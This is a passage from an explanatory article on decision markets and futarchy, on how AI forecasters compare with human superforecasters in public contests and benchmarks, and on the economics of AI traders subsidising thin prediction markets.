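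Solana Compass says that Hawkins spent $250,000, but he would have got most or all of it back, because the software in effect cancelled every trade in the pass market when the proposal failed. The traders who stopped him therefore made no profit from those trades. They stood to gain only if the proposal passed, and their own selling helped to prevent that. The episode shows that traders will oppose an obvious grab even for an uncertain reward, but it doesn't show that a failed attempt is expensive.

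Traders who swing a decision do have to put up money, because their trades stand. Felipe Montealegre, whose firm Theia invests in MetaDAO, told Bankless about a proposal he thought would harm a project in which Theia had a small stake. Theia offered to buy heavily in the fail market, and the proposal failed "largely because of us trading the market". He considers this fair, since Theia then had to own the tokens it had bid for. Nobody can tell whether the market worked as intended or let one investor block a good idea, because nobody saw what the token would have been worth had the proposal passed.

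Insiders also trade in these markets, and Proph3t considers it an open question whether they should. MetaDAO gave its first 10,000 tokens to a small group of its two founders and 94 other recipients. But the founders do not always get their way. Proph3t opposed an early proposal to create a public market for META because he expected it to add only 5–15% to the token's value. Traders put the token's price at more than double if the proposal passed, and it passed.

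The founders lost a larger contest in October 2025, when MetaDAO's team proposed selling $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the price was 30–40% below market and that traders rejected the deal after $878,800 of trading. The sale would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%, so a 30% discount would have cost them about 2% of each token's value. Approving the deal would have made sense only if traders believed the extra money and the new investors were worth more than that.

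META rose more than 16% after the rejection. The rise is consistent with the deal having been a bad one, but a popular token launch on the platform was also supporting the price. Later that month traders approved a plan to sell up to two million tokens, which brought in $10 million, so they were not opposed to raising money in general. DBA's co-founder conceded that the discount had been too large and said that posting fixed terms for a public vote was the wrong approach. MetaDAO's traders could only accept or reject the posted terms, whereas a board can adjust a deal in private as the price moves.

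### When investors wanted their money back

Ranger Finance, a trading platform, sold its token through MetaDAO around January 2026. Within three days of the sale, investors proposed spending $2 million of the proceeds on buying tokens back, according to SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins*. In March they proposed liquidating the treasury, alleging that Ranger had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract investment.

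The proposal to liquidate Ranger Finance passed after three days of trading. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that $5.04 million was taken out of the treasury and trading pools to return to holders. Supporters said the market had protected investors from a team that failed to deliver. Critics replied that impatient traders had cut off a young company before it had time to grow. Ranger has since closed, and SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026) reports that the liquidation was a major factor, along with a later attack on another platform, Drift.

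The result does not show whether the allegation was true. Whenever a token sells for less than its share of the cash, holders gain immediately from liquidation, whatever they think of the accounts. Pine Analytics thinks winding up such a project is efficient, but doubts that these markets have enough large traders yet to value projects reliably. A low price could mean that the business is bad or that few people have studied it, and the rule does not distinguish between the two.

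A market can also be a formality when one group owns most of the tokens. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private* describes a group that already held a supermajority of a token called ZKFG. It won approval to buy out the other holders at 15 cents a token if it put up the money within a week. The size of its stake discouraged opposition, and the group could presumably also have won an ordinary vote.

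### Optimism's grants contest

In 2025 Optimism, which supports a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared a market's choice of grant recipients with a committee's. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* covers 22 projects that wanted grants of 100,000 OP, the network's own token. Forecasters bet on how much each project's "total value locked", the money users had deposited in it, would grow on the Superchain between 20 March and 12 June if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received a grant. The Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, ranked the same projects separately.

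Optimism's forecasters traded with play money, and the best of them won prizes in real OP. People who had contributed to Optimism's governance started with larger balances. Optimism removed 4,122 sign-ups that looked like bots, about nine in ten of the total. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, and about 89% of these forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

| Project | Forecast growth | Market's rank | Council's rank |
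|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Outside top 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Outside top 10 |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The market's top five grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. The market chose the two best performers but also the worst, while the council's choices were closer to the middle. Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well as the council. But luck could easily account for the result, because the lists differed by only three projects and most of the gap came from one of them, Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by a single point.

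The forecasts were poor. The five winners were forecast to grow by a total of $239 million, but a council member who replied to the findings put their actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast and recorded no growth, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted. Polynomial won the last of the market's five grants ahead of Silo, although their forecasts differed by less than $100,000 and the winners' forecasts were about $40 million too high on average.

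Optimism suggests several reasons. Forecasters had no money to lose, the market's starting settings may have anchored their estimates, and some people may have bet to win grants for projects they liked. The prize rules may have contributed too. Under the rules in Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), percentage profit counted for three-quarters of each forecaster's score, which favours people who bet a small balance on an unlikely outcome.

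The council member also objected to the comparison. The council had received little more than a list of names, without the grant plans it usually examines, and the member had left some voting slots blank. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal process. Either way, the contest did not test the council at its best. The member suggested that randomly chosen projects would have been a better control.

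A more basic problem is that Optimism ran no market on how each project would grow without a grant, so the contest favoured projects likely to grow anyway over those the money would help most. MetaDAO's fail market at least prices the alternative, although people dispute whether the gap between two such prices measures cause and effect.

### Organisations without a token

A hospital or a ministry has no token price to maximise. A listed company has a share price, but few single decisions move it enough to clear the margin a decision market requires. If the firm with the countertop oven were worth $1 billion, a 3% margin would block the launch unless traders expected it to add at least $30 million to the firm's value. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* also concludes that such markets suit only major decisions. Helius reports the criticism that they might work for deciding whether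 to dismiss a chief executive but not a division head.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a way to choose projects for the MARS research programme without a token price. The organisers picked a few yes-or-no outcomes, planned a separate forecast of each, and used the average to compare projects. They do not claim that these outcomes are the best measures of research. Their method also requires somebody to choose the outcomes, word the questions and later judge the answers, which a token price avoids.

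## How accurate are AI forecasters?

The five projects that won Optimism's grants contest grew about an eighth as much as its market had forecast. An institution that plans to act on forecasts needs more accurate ones. In 2026, the best AI forecasters did about as well as the best human forecasters in three public contests, mostly on short-term questions about public events. How well they would do on an institution's own questions is much less certain.

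### Ten bots against ten Pros

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with its Pros in a series of tournaments now named FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten Pros forecast 99 of the same questions.

Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

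A head-to-head score compares the two teams. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(B/P),

where B is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and P is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. A negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros give the oven a 75% chance of meeting its profit target and the bots give it 60%. If the oven meets the target, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22.3. If it misses, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47.0. The more confident team gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong.

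| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bot "team" was a single bot, as Metaculus noted at the time. In autumn 2025, the bots competed without Pros.

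If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. On the same basis, the Pros would have given it 50.6% in spring 2026 and 50.1% that summer.

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 93% of the time. Either team could still be several points better, according to the last range in the table, which is calculated from that p-value. But the 2026 results rule out a gap as wide as the one in 2025. They don't show whether the bots are still catching up, because the change between spring and summer could also be luck.

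An institution may want to buy one forecasting system, not ten, so the ranking of individuals matters too. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but the best Pros may still be ahead of any single bot. (Adding more bots is no remedy, since a team of all 274 summer entrants did far worse than the best ten.)

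The Pros probably also had some help from AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people. If the Pros did use AI, then AI working alone did about as well in the contest as skilled people working with it.

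Pasting a question into a chatbot would produce a less accurate forecast than the bot team's. The best placing of Metaculus's own simple bots fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other entrants learned to get more out of the same models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. Building a specialised system does not take a large company, as hobbyists showed by making seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

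### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on many more questions. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public statistics, such as share prices, economic data and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people already bet on or forecast the answers. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

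The Institute converts each forecaster's Brier score into an index by adjusting it for the difficulty of the questions, taking the square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. He points out that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened. Even the best forecasters' score is closer to 50 than to 100, though nobody knows how much higher a score is possible.

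*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model tested, GPT-4.5. In May 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which suit machines because they reward looking up many figures and working out how often something has happened before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system had also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

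Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Institute compared constantly improving AI forecasters with a human score that had not been updated since July 2024. The superforecasters had not made a new forecast for two years. The company adds that they had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in.

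The Institute had already warned that its adjustment for comparing old and new questions becomes less reliable over time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence for parity is stronger than the evidence for an AI lead. The human sample is also small. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed ForecastBench's data and counted 39 superforecasters who forecast on one day. Only 57 of their market questions have since resolved.

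FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, and they can talk to each other. In its July reply, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and noted that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results Metaculus had published by then, but the spring and summer seasons have since shown almost no gap between Pros and bots, so the case for parity no longer depends on the 2024 baseline.

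The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. When Alexander reviewed the field on 19 November, he still cited the July announcement as his evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

### Forecasting with a price to start from

Good Judgment's other complaint, which matters more to an institution, is that ForecastBench shows entrants market prices. For each market question, they see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it may have done little more than repeat them. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

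Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the price and adding nothing. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Anyone copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to have improved on the market price. But Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. None did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests.

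The last line of the table is the most worrying for the firm with the oven, because its launch will have no public market price to start from. Without a price, the simple models did little better than answering 50% every time. This probably exaggerates the problem, since these models lacked the research tools a serious AI forecaster would use. Even so, a high score on market questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions that have no market.

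The *Financial Times* found a similar reliance on prices when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the system matched the market's accuracy, and its written reasoning cited market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed cut rates, but this one success proves little. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0, against about 0.006 for a market at 92%, and they would have scored 1 if the Fed had left rates alone.

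### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which people and bots answer about fifty questions over a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus releases a batch of questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes, which only people can win (Metaculus, 2026). Each entrant's score on a question depends on how much better or worse their forecasts were than everyone else's over the whole time the question was open.

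In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places.

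laertes won. Standings that FutureSearch drew from Metaculus and published in November give it 1,099 points. FutureSearch's own bot, which had been outside the top five in August, had 1,022 and beat the third-placed person, so at most two people finished ahead of it.

De Neufville warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. With only fifty questions, luck can affect the results a lot. Of the ten people who did best in spring, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Bots can also check for news far more often than a person would. Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel, and read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for another. Following the news this closely is useful to an institution, but it is a different skill from judging an uncertain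 situation well.

### How the questions differ from an institution's

FutureEval includes questions about companies, such as Tesla's deliveries, but these differ from a question about the oven's sales because almost nothing about an unreleased oven is public. Tesla publishes its deliveries every quarter, and analysts and journalists write about them constantly, so a forecaster can look up earlier quarters, factory closures and other people's estimates.

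Contest questions also resolve quickly. Every question in the spring tournament had an answer by the end of May, less than five months after the tournament began. It would take nearly a year to find out whether the oven met its profit target, and many investments take much longer to assess.

Accuracy also depends on how clearly questions are worded. Metaculus employs people to write precise questions but still had to annul 30 of the 327 in the spring tournament. Bot makers told Metaculus that misreading the detailed terms of questions caused some of their worst misses. A manager who writes one question a month would probably write questions that are easier to misread.

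Good Judgment forecasts on topics that decision-makers bring to it, which it says include new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data. In its client work, it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters. It admits that the sample is small, and it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its questions are more like an institution's than ForecastBench's are.

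All three contests also compare AI with elite forecasters, whom few institutions employ. The kitchen firm would more likely choose between an AI forecaster and its own sales planners, who forecast less skilfully but know the business. None of the contests compares AI with people like them. The evidence applies best to questions about the outside world, like most of Koch's.

### Where accuracy drops

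The bots' accuracy relative to the Pros seems to depend somewhat on the type of question. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.51 against the Pros on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numerical questions. A year earlier it had trailed by at least 14 points on all three types. An advantage on numerical questions would be useful to a firm forecasting sales or costs. But the 2026 comparison included only 27 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight.

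Differences between topics are harder to measure. In July, Astral Codex Ten guessed that bots were very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else. One of Preseen's bots had just beaten every human in Market Pulse, Metaculus's contest on financial questions. The following season, a person won Market Pulse and a bot won the general Cup. The gaps are probably too small, and the contests too short, to show whether bots or people are better at a given topic.

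AI forecasters' accuracy may depend more on how uncertain a question is than on its topic. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, meaning traders considered the outcomes nearly certain. Institutions have little reason to pay for forecasts of such outcomes. Their decisions depend on uncertain questions, which make up a smaller part of the benchmark.

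There is very little evidence about how accurate AI forecasters are over long horizons. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes and $8 of research, while Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that AI can reproduce a superforecaster's answer for much less money, but nobody will know for years whether any of them was right. The same two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement is working for such a treaty, admitted that he set those numbers aside because he doubted that AI forecasters were good at questions so unlike those in the contests.

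Forecasters have the clearest record of failure on AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. The 15% chance given to a bot winning the summer Cup was also too low.

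Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove bad forecasting. Alexander reports that some experts see no problem to explain. A long run of misses in the same direction is harder to dismiss. These misses may share a cause, since anyone who underestimates the pace of AI will be wrong about many questions at once. That makes the error more dangerous for an institution, because asking ten questions about AI would not average it out. A good record on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of how well an AI forecaster would answer the questions Google's executives had about their rivals' models.

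### Testing a forecaster on past decisions

An institution could test an AI forecaster's accuracy on events from the institution's own history. FutureSearch uses a method called pastcasting, in which the system forecasts events that have already happened, using only web pages saved before a chosen date. Its current test has 2,386 questions. On the yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch's best system has a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.112, Claude Opus 5 has 0.116 and the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash has 0.146, so the choice of model noticeably affects accuracy.

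A model may remember the answer from its training instead of forecasting it. FutureSearch checked for this by asking Claude Opus 5 about five events from May 2026, the last month covered by its training data, including the winner of the Kentucky Derby. The model got none right. FutureSearch also looked for unusually confident answers and for searches that only made sense with hindsight, and found no sign of leaked answers. It concedes that newer models may still do better because they know more recent news.

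A firm can largely avoid that danger by testing the AI on unpublished records, which the model cannot have seen in training. The kitchen firm could take its last fifty launches, give the AI only the documents that existed when the directors made each decision, and compare its forecasts with the sales team's forecasts from the time. The firm would have to remove every document written after the decision, including old plans that had since been updated. The test would also cover only products the firm launched.

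## Can AI traders fix thin markets?

An accurate forecast improves a market's price only if somebody bets on it. Many Google employees stopped trading once they did badly, whereas an AI trader will bet on a question about a countertop oven as readily as on one about an election. But running an AI trader costs money, which its operator will want to recover. In most betting markets, that money comes from other people's bad bets. A market on one firm's decision attracts few bettors, so the firm has to supply the money itself. Cheap AI forecasts can cut the amount from hundreds of dollars per question to a few dollars, but only where they are accurate enough to correct the price.

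### Why useful markets stay thin

Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides potential traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who hope to profit from better analysis. Savers stay away because one trader's winnings are another's losses and the platform takes a fee, whereas shares and bonds tend to grow in value.

Gamblers want quick results from events they already follow. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress at the Napoli Cup, a tournament with no players from the world's top 86. A bet on next year's operating profit takes longer to settle than either and is much duller. It also locks up money that could be earning interest.

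That leaves the sharps, who would rather not trade only with each other. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey described the extreme case in their 1982 no-trade theorem, in which perfectly rational traders refuse every offer. Real sharps are less cautious because many of them think they are better than their rivals, but fewer of them trade when there are no gamblers to profit from.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found this pattern of winners and losers in 2024 election records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. People who made a single trade earned the lowest returns and put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. Traders with more than 5,000 trades earned the highest returns and accounted for 79% of the volume.

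Kalshi's prices for the presidential race beat all three poll-based models, but a single election favours whichever forecaster leaned towards the winner. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, with less than $250,000 of trading in total, FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model did better, with a Brier score of 0.192. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was hardly better than answering 50% every time. Kalshi opened those markets only six days before the vote, so traders also had little time to trade.

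Prediction markets have grown enormously since the Works in Progress essay predicted they would stay small. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* puts the combined volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at more than $44 billion in 2025. Hanania concludes in *prediction markets need prestige* that this growth disproved the essay's main thesis but supported some of its larger points. Much of the new money went to markets that don't help a firm that wants a price for its oven. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's when Astral Codex Ten reported the figures, and another $686,000 was bet on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

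### What a sponsor has to pay

With an automated market maker, the sponsor, rather than gamblers, provides the money that informed traders win. How much the sponsor must provide depends on what it costs traders to find out that a price is wrong.

Suppose the market conditional on a launch opens at 50 cents and the launch is certain to go ahead. An AI trader researches the oven, correctly puts the chance of hitting the profit target at 60%, and buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Under the LMSR, its expected gain is

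b × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5)] = 0.0201b.

With b = $100, that comes to $2.01. Astral Codex Ten's forecast about the common cold cost $8, so a trader who paid that much for research would expect to lose $5.99. The trader would break even if b were about $397, which would make the sponsor's greatest possible loss, b ln 2, about $275. If the research cost 10 cents, b could be about $5 and the greatest possible loss would be $3.44.

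The $275 is a reserve, and the firm would rarely lose all of it. If trading stops at 60 cents, the sponsor loses $72 when the oven hits its target and gains $89 when it misses. If 60% is the right probability, the average loss is $8, exactly what the research cost. (The firm could also have bought the same forecast for $8 and skipped the market.)

The size of the error matters more than anything else in this calculation:

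| Correction to the price | Trader's expected gain | Sponsor's greatest loss if research costs $8 | If research costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.0050b | $1,107 | $13.84 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.0201b | $275 | $3.44 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.0823b | $67 | $0.84 |

Halving the error requires roughly four times the reserve, so a small subsidy pays traders to correct large errors but not small ones. That could be a problem for the oven decision, because the directors are comparing prices of 62 and 55 cents, and a five-cent error in either would shrink the gap to two cents or widen it to twelve.

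These figures also understate the reserve a sponsor needs, because they assume the trader knows before paying for research that it will find an error. If only one forecast in four reveals a ten-point error and the others confirm the price, the sponsor needs four times the reserve, or about $1,100 for research costing $8. The market maker also pays for each correction only once, so a second AI trader that spends another $8 and arrives at 60% too earns nothing, because the price is already there. The second trader can profit only if it knows something the first one missed, but Begin and colleagues found that AI traders tend to be wrong on the same questions.

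Conditional contracts need an even larger reserve. Bets on an option are cancelled if the directors don't choose it, so if they have only a 10% chance of choosing it, the trader's expected gain falls to a tenth. For that gain to cover an $8 forecast, b must rise to about $3,970, which raises the sponsor's greatest possible loss to about $2,750. Even if the forecast costs only 10 cents, the greatest possible loss is about $34.

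The trader's position looks unappealing too. It stakes $887, and nine times out of ten the bet is cancelled and it gets the stake back but loses the $8 it spent on research. Otherwise, it wins $724 or loses the $887. An employee would probably decline the bet. A company running AI traders in thousands of such markets could rely on occasional large wins to cover the cost of the cancelled bets, which gives it an advantage over human traders.

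The larger reserve does not raise the sponsor's average cost per forecast, because the sponsor also pays only when the bets stand. A firm choosing among ten equally likely options can use the same $2,750 for all ten markets, since it will cancel at least nine of them. It would pay out about $80 on average, or $8 per forecast.

Works in Progress argues that few sponsors are likely to subsidize a market. People can use a public price without contributing to it, and a subsidy has to attract a whole crowd when the sponsor could hire one good team. A firm that keeps its prices internal mostly avoids the free riders. Cheap AI labour weakens the second objection by making a crowd cheaper to attract, but it also makes a good team cheaper to hire.

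### Markets with $10 of volume

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the best-known case that AI will fix small markets. In a January 2024 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), he argued that people will ignore a market with a $50 subsidy but thousands of AIs will "swarm all over the question". He reasoned that any one question might pay very little, but building an AI that forecasts well in general could be worth millions.

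By November he was thinking of even smaller markets. He predicted that AI could get "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024). He had in mind millions of markets on decisions that matter little individually. A skilled person won't spend hours on a question to make a few hundred dollars, and most of these questions would offer far less.

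Under the LMSR, if moving the price from 50 to 60 cents takes $10 of buying, b is about $45 and the sponsor could lose at most $31. The trader's expected gain is 90 cents. If the price is only five points out and correcting it takes $10, the expected gain drops to 48 cents. So Buterin is right if a forecast costing less than about 90 cents can find a ten-point error. The $8 forecast costs far more than the trader could expect to gain in such a market.

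Forecasts at that cost may be less accurate, since the cheaper model in FutureSearch's test of past events did worse than the best system. If traders can earn only enough to pay for the cheaper forecast, they will still correct a market price that is badly wrong, but they will have no reason to run the better system.

The swarm is less plausible. A $50 reserve sets b at about $72, so correcting a ten-point error earns $1.45 in total. Even if traders push the price to the correct answer, together they can win no more than $50. A thousand AIs spending 10 cents each would spend $100 competing for at most $50. Operators would notice the losses and drop out until only a few were left, unless they had other reasons to take part, such as building a reputation.

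A few AI traders may be enough to make a thin market useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) imagines a search engine for questions about the future, in which a user pays a small sum to subsidise a question and several competing bots answer it within seconds. The blogger would also like people to bet against the bots when common sense shows the bots are wrong, but concedes that answers would then take longer and that people would have to be paid for their work.

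### AI traders with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices and a record of its own positions. It could then search the web, write notes for later and trade. From 9 February the models also traded real money on Polymarket. They could search the whole Polymarket site for opportunities, but on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 types of market.

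| Model | Kalshi return, 8 weeks | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return, 4 weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

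All six models lost money on Kalshi. In the weeks when they were using both sites, the paper reports an average return of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket. Choosing their own markets may have helped them on Polymarket. But they made only 481 trades there, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi over a longer period, and one model lost nothing because it never traded. The smaller losses are therefore weak evidence that the models forecast better on Polymarket.

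The Kalshi results mainly reflect weather bets, which made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when it first entered a market best predicted its results, and that doing more research made no clear difference. Accuracy did not guarantee a profit. Grok 4.20 won more than half its settled bets and lost a fifth of its money, while GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third and lost less. The share of bets won doesn't reflect the odds or the amounts at stake.

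Trading costs explain some of the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents might resell for only 48. The models closed more than half their positions early and paid this cost each time.

They also did little to make the markets less thin. They could accept other people's offers but not post their own, and many of their orders failed because nobody was selling at the right price. An automated market maker would have filled those orders. The AI traders were general-purpose models from around the start of 2026 with a basic search tool, so their losses are weak evidence of what specialised AI forecasters can earn.

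*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed recorded prices and offers from four Kalshi events in January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York's temperature and American football. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, started each event with $1,000 and lost 2.77% overall. A program that traded at random lost 0.13%, and a simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%.

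The AI lost more money than the random program because it traded 25 times as many contracts. It lost about 5 cents per contract, and the random program lost about 6. Fees made frequent trading expensive. At a price of 50 cents, accepting someone else's offer cost 1.75 cents per contract, and posting an offer for others to accept cost 0.44 cents. The rule mostly posted offers, and nearly all its profit came from the Bitcoin event. Four events and one weak model are too little evidence to judge AI traders by, but they show how quickly a trader without an edge can lose money by trading often.

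Specialised forecasting companies report the opposite. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. These results show that a good AI trader can find many wrong prices. We can't infer from them what a typical one earns, because people whose bots lost everything have less reason to talk about it at a conference.

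Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the feat. He said that his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi, and that rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. The blogger adds that a person might spend hours finding and studying a wrong price, then stake only a few thousand dollars before their own bets corrected it. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

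A firm's market on its own oven would offer no such winnings, because it has no crowd of sports fans making bad bets. Success on Kalshi shows that AI traders can correct prices when they can profit from doing so, but the firm would have to provide the money for those profits.

### Bets that take years to settle

A larger subsidy cannot fully solve the problem of locked-up money. Suppose a contract will settle in two years, a trader puts its chance of paying $1 at 60%, and a bank pays 4% a year. The trader should stop buying when the price reaches about 55.5 cents, because 55.5 cents in the bank would grow to 60 cents in two years. Raising b lets the trader buy more contracts before the price reaches 55.5 cents, but the trader should still stop there. Making research cheaper doesn't help either, because an AI trader's operator can also put money in a bank.

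Paying interest on stakes addresses the long-horizon problem, and Kalshi and Polymarket have both begun to do so. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in 400 simulated markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw its own sample of 200 trials of the event, which had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could invest their remaining cash. In the two-year version, a safe investment returned 8% and a risky one returned 20% on average.

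| | 4 days | 2 years | 4 days, interest paid | 2 years, interest paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Average error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
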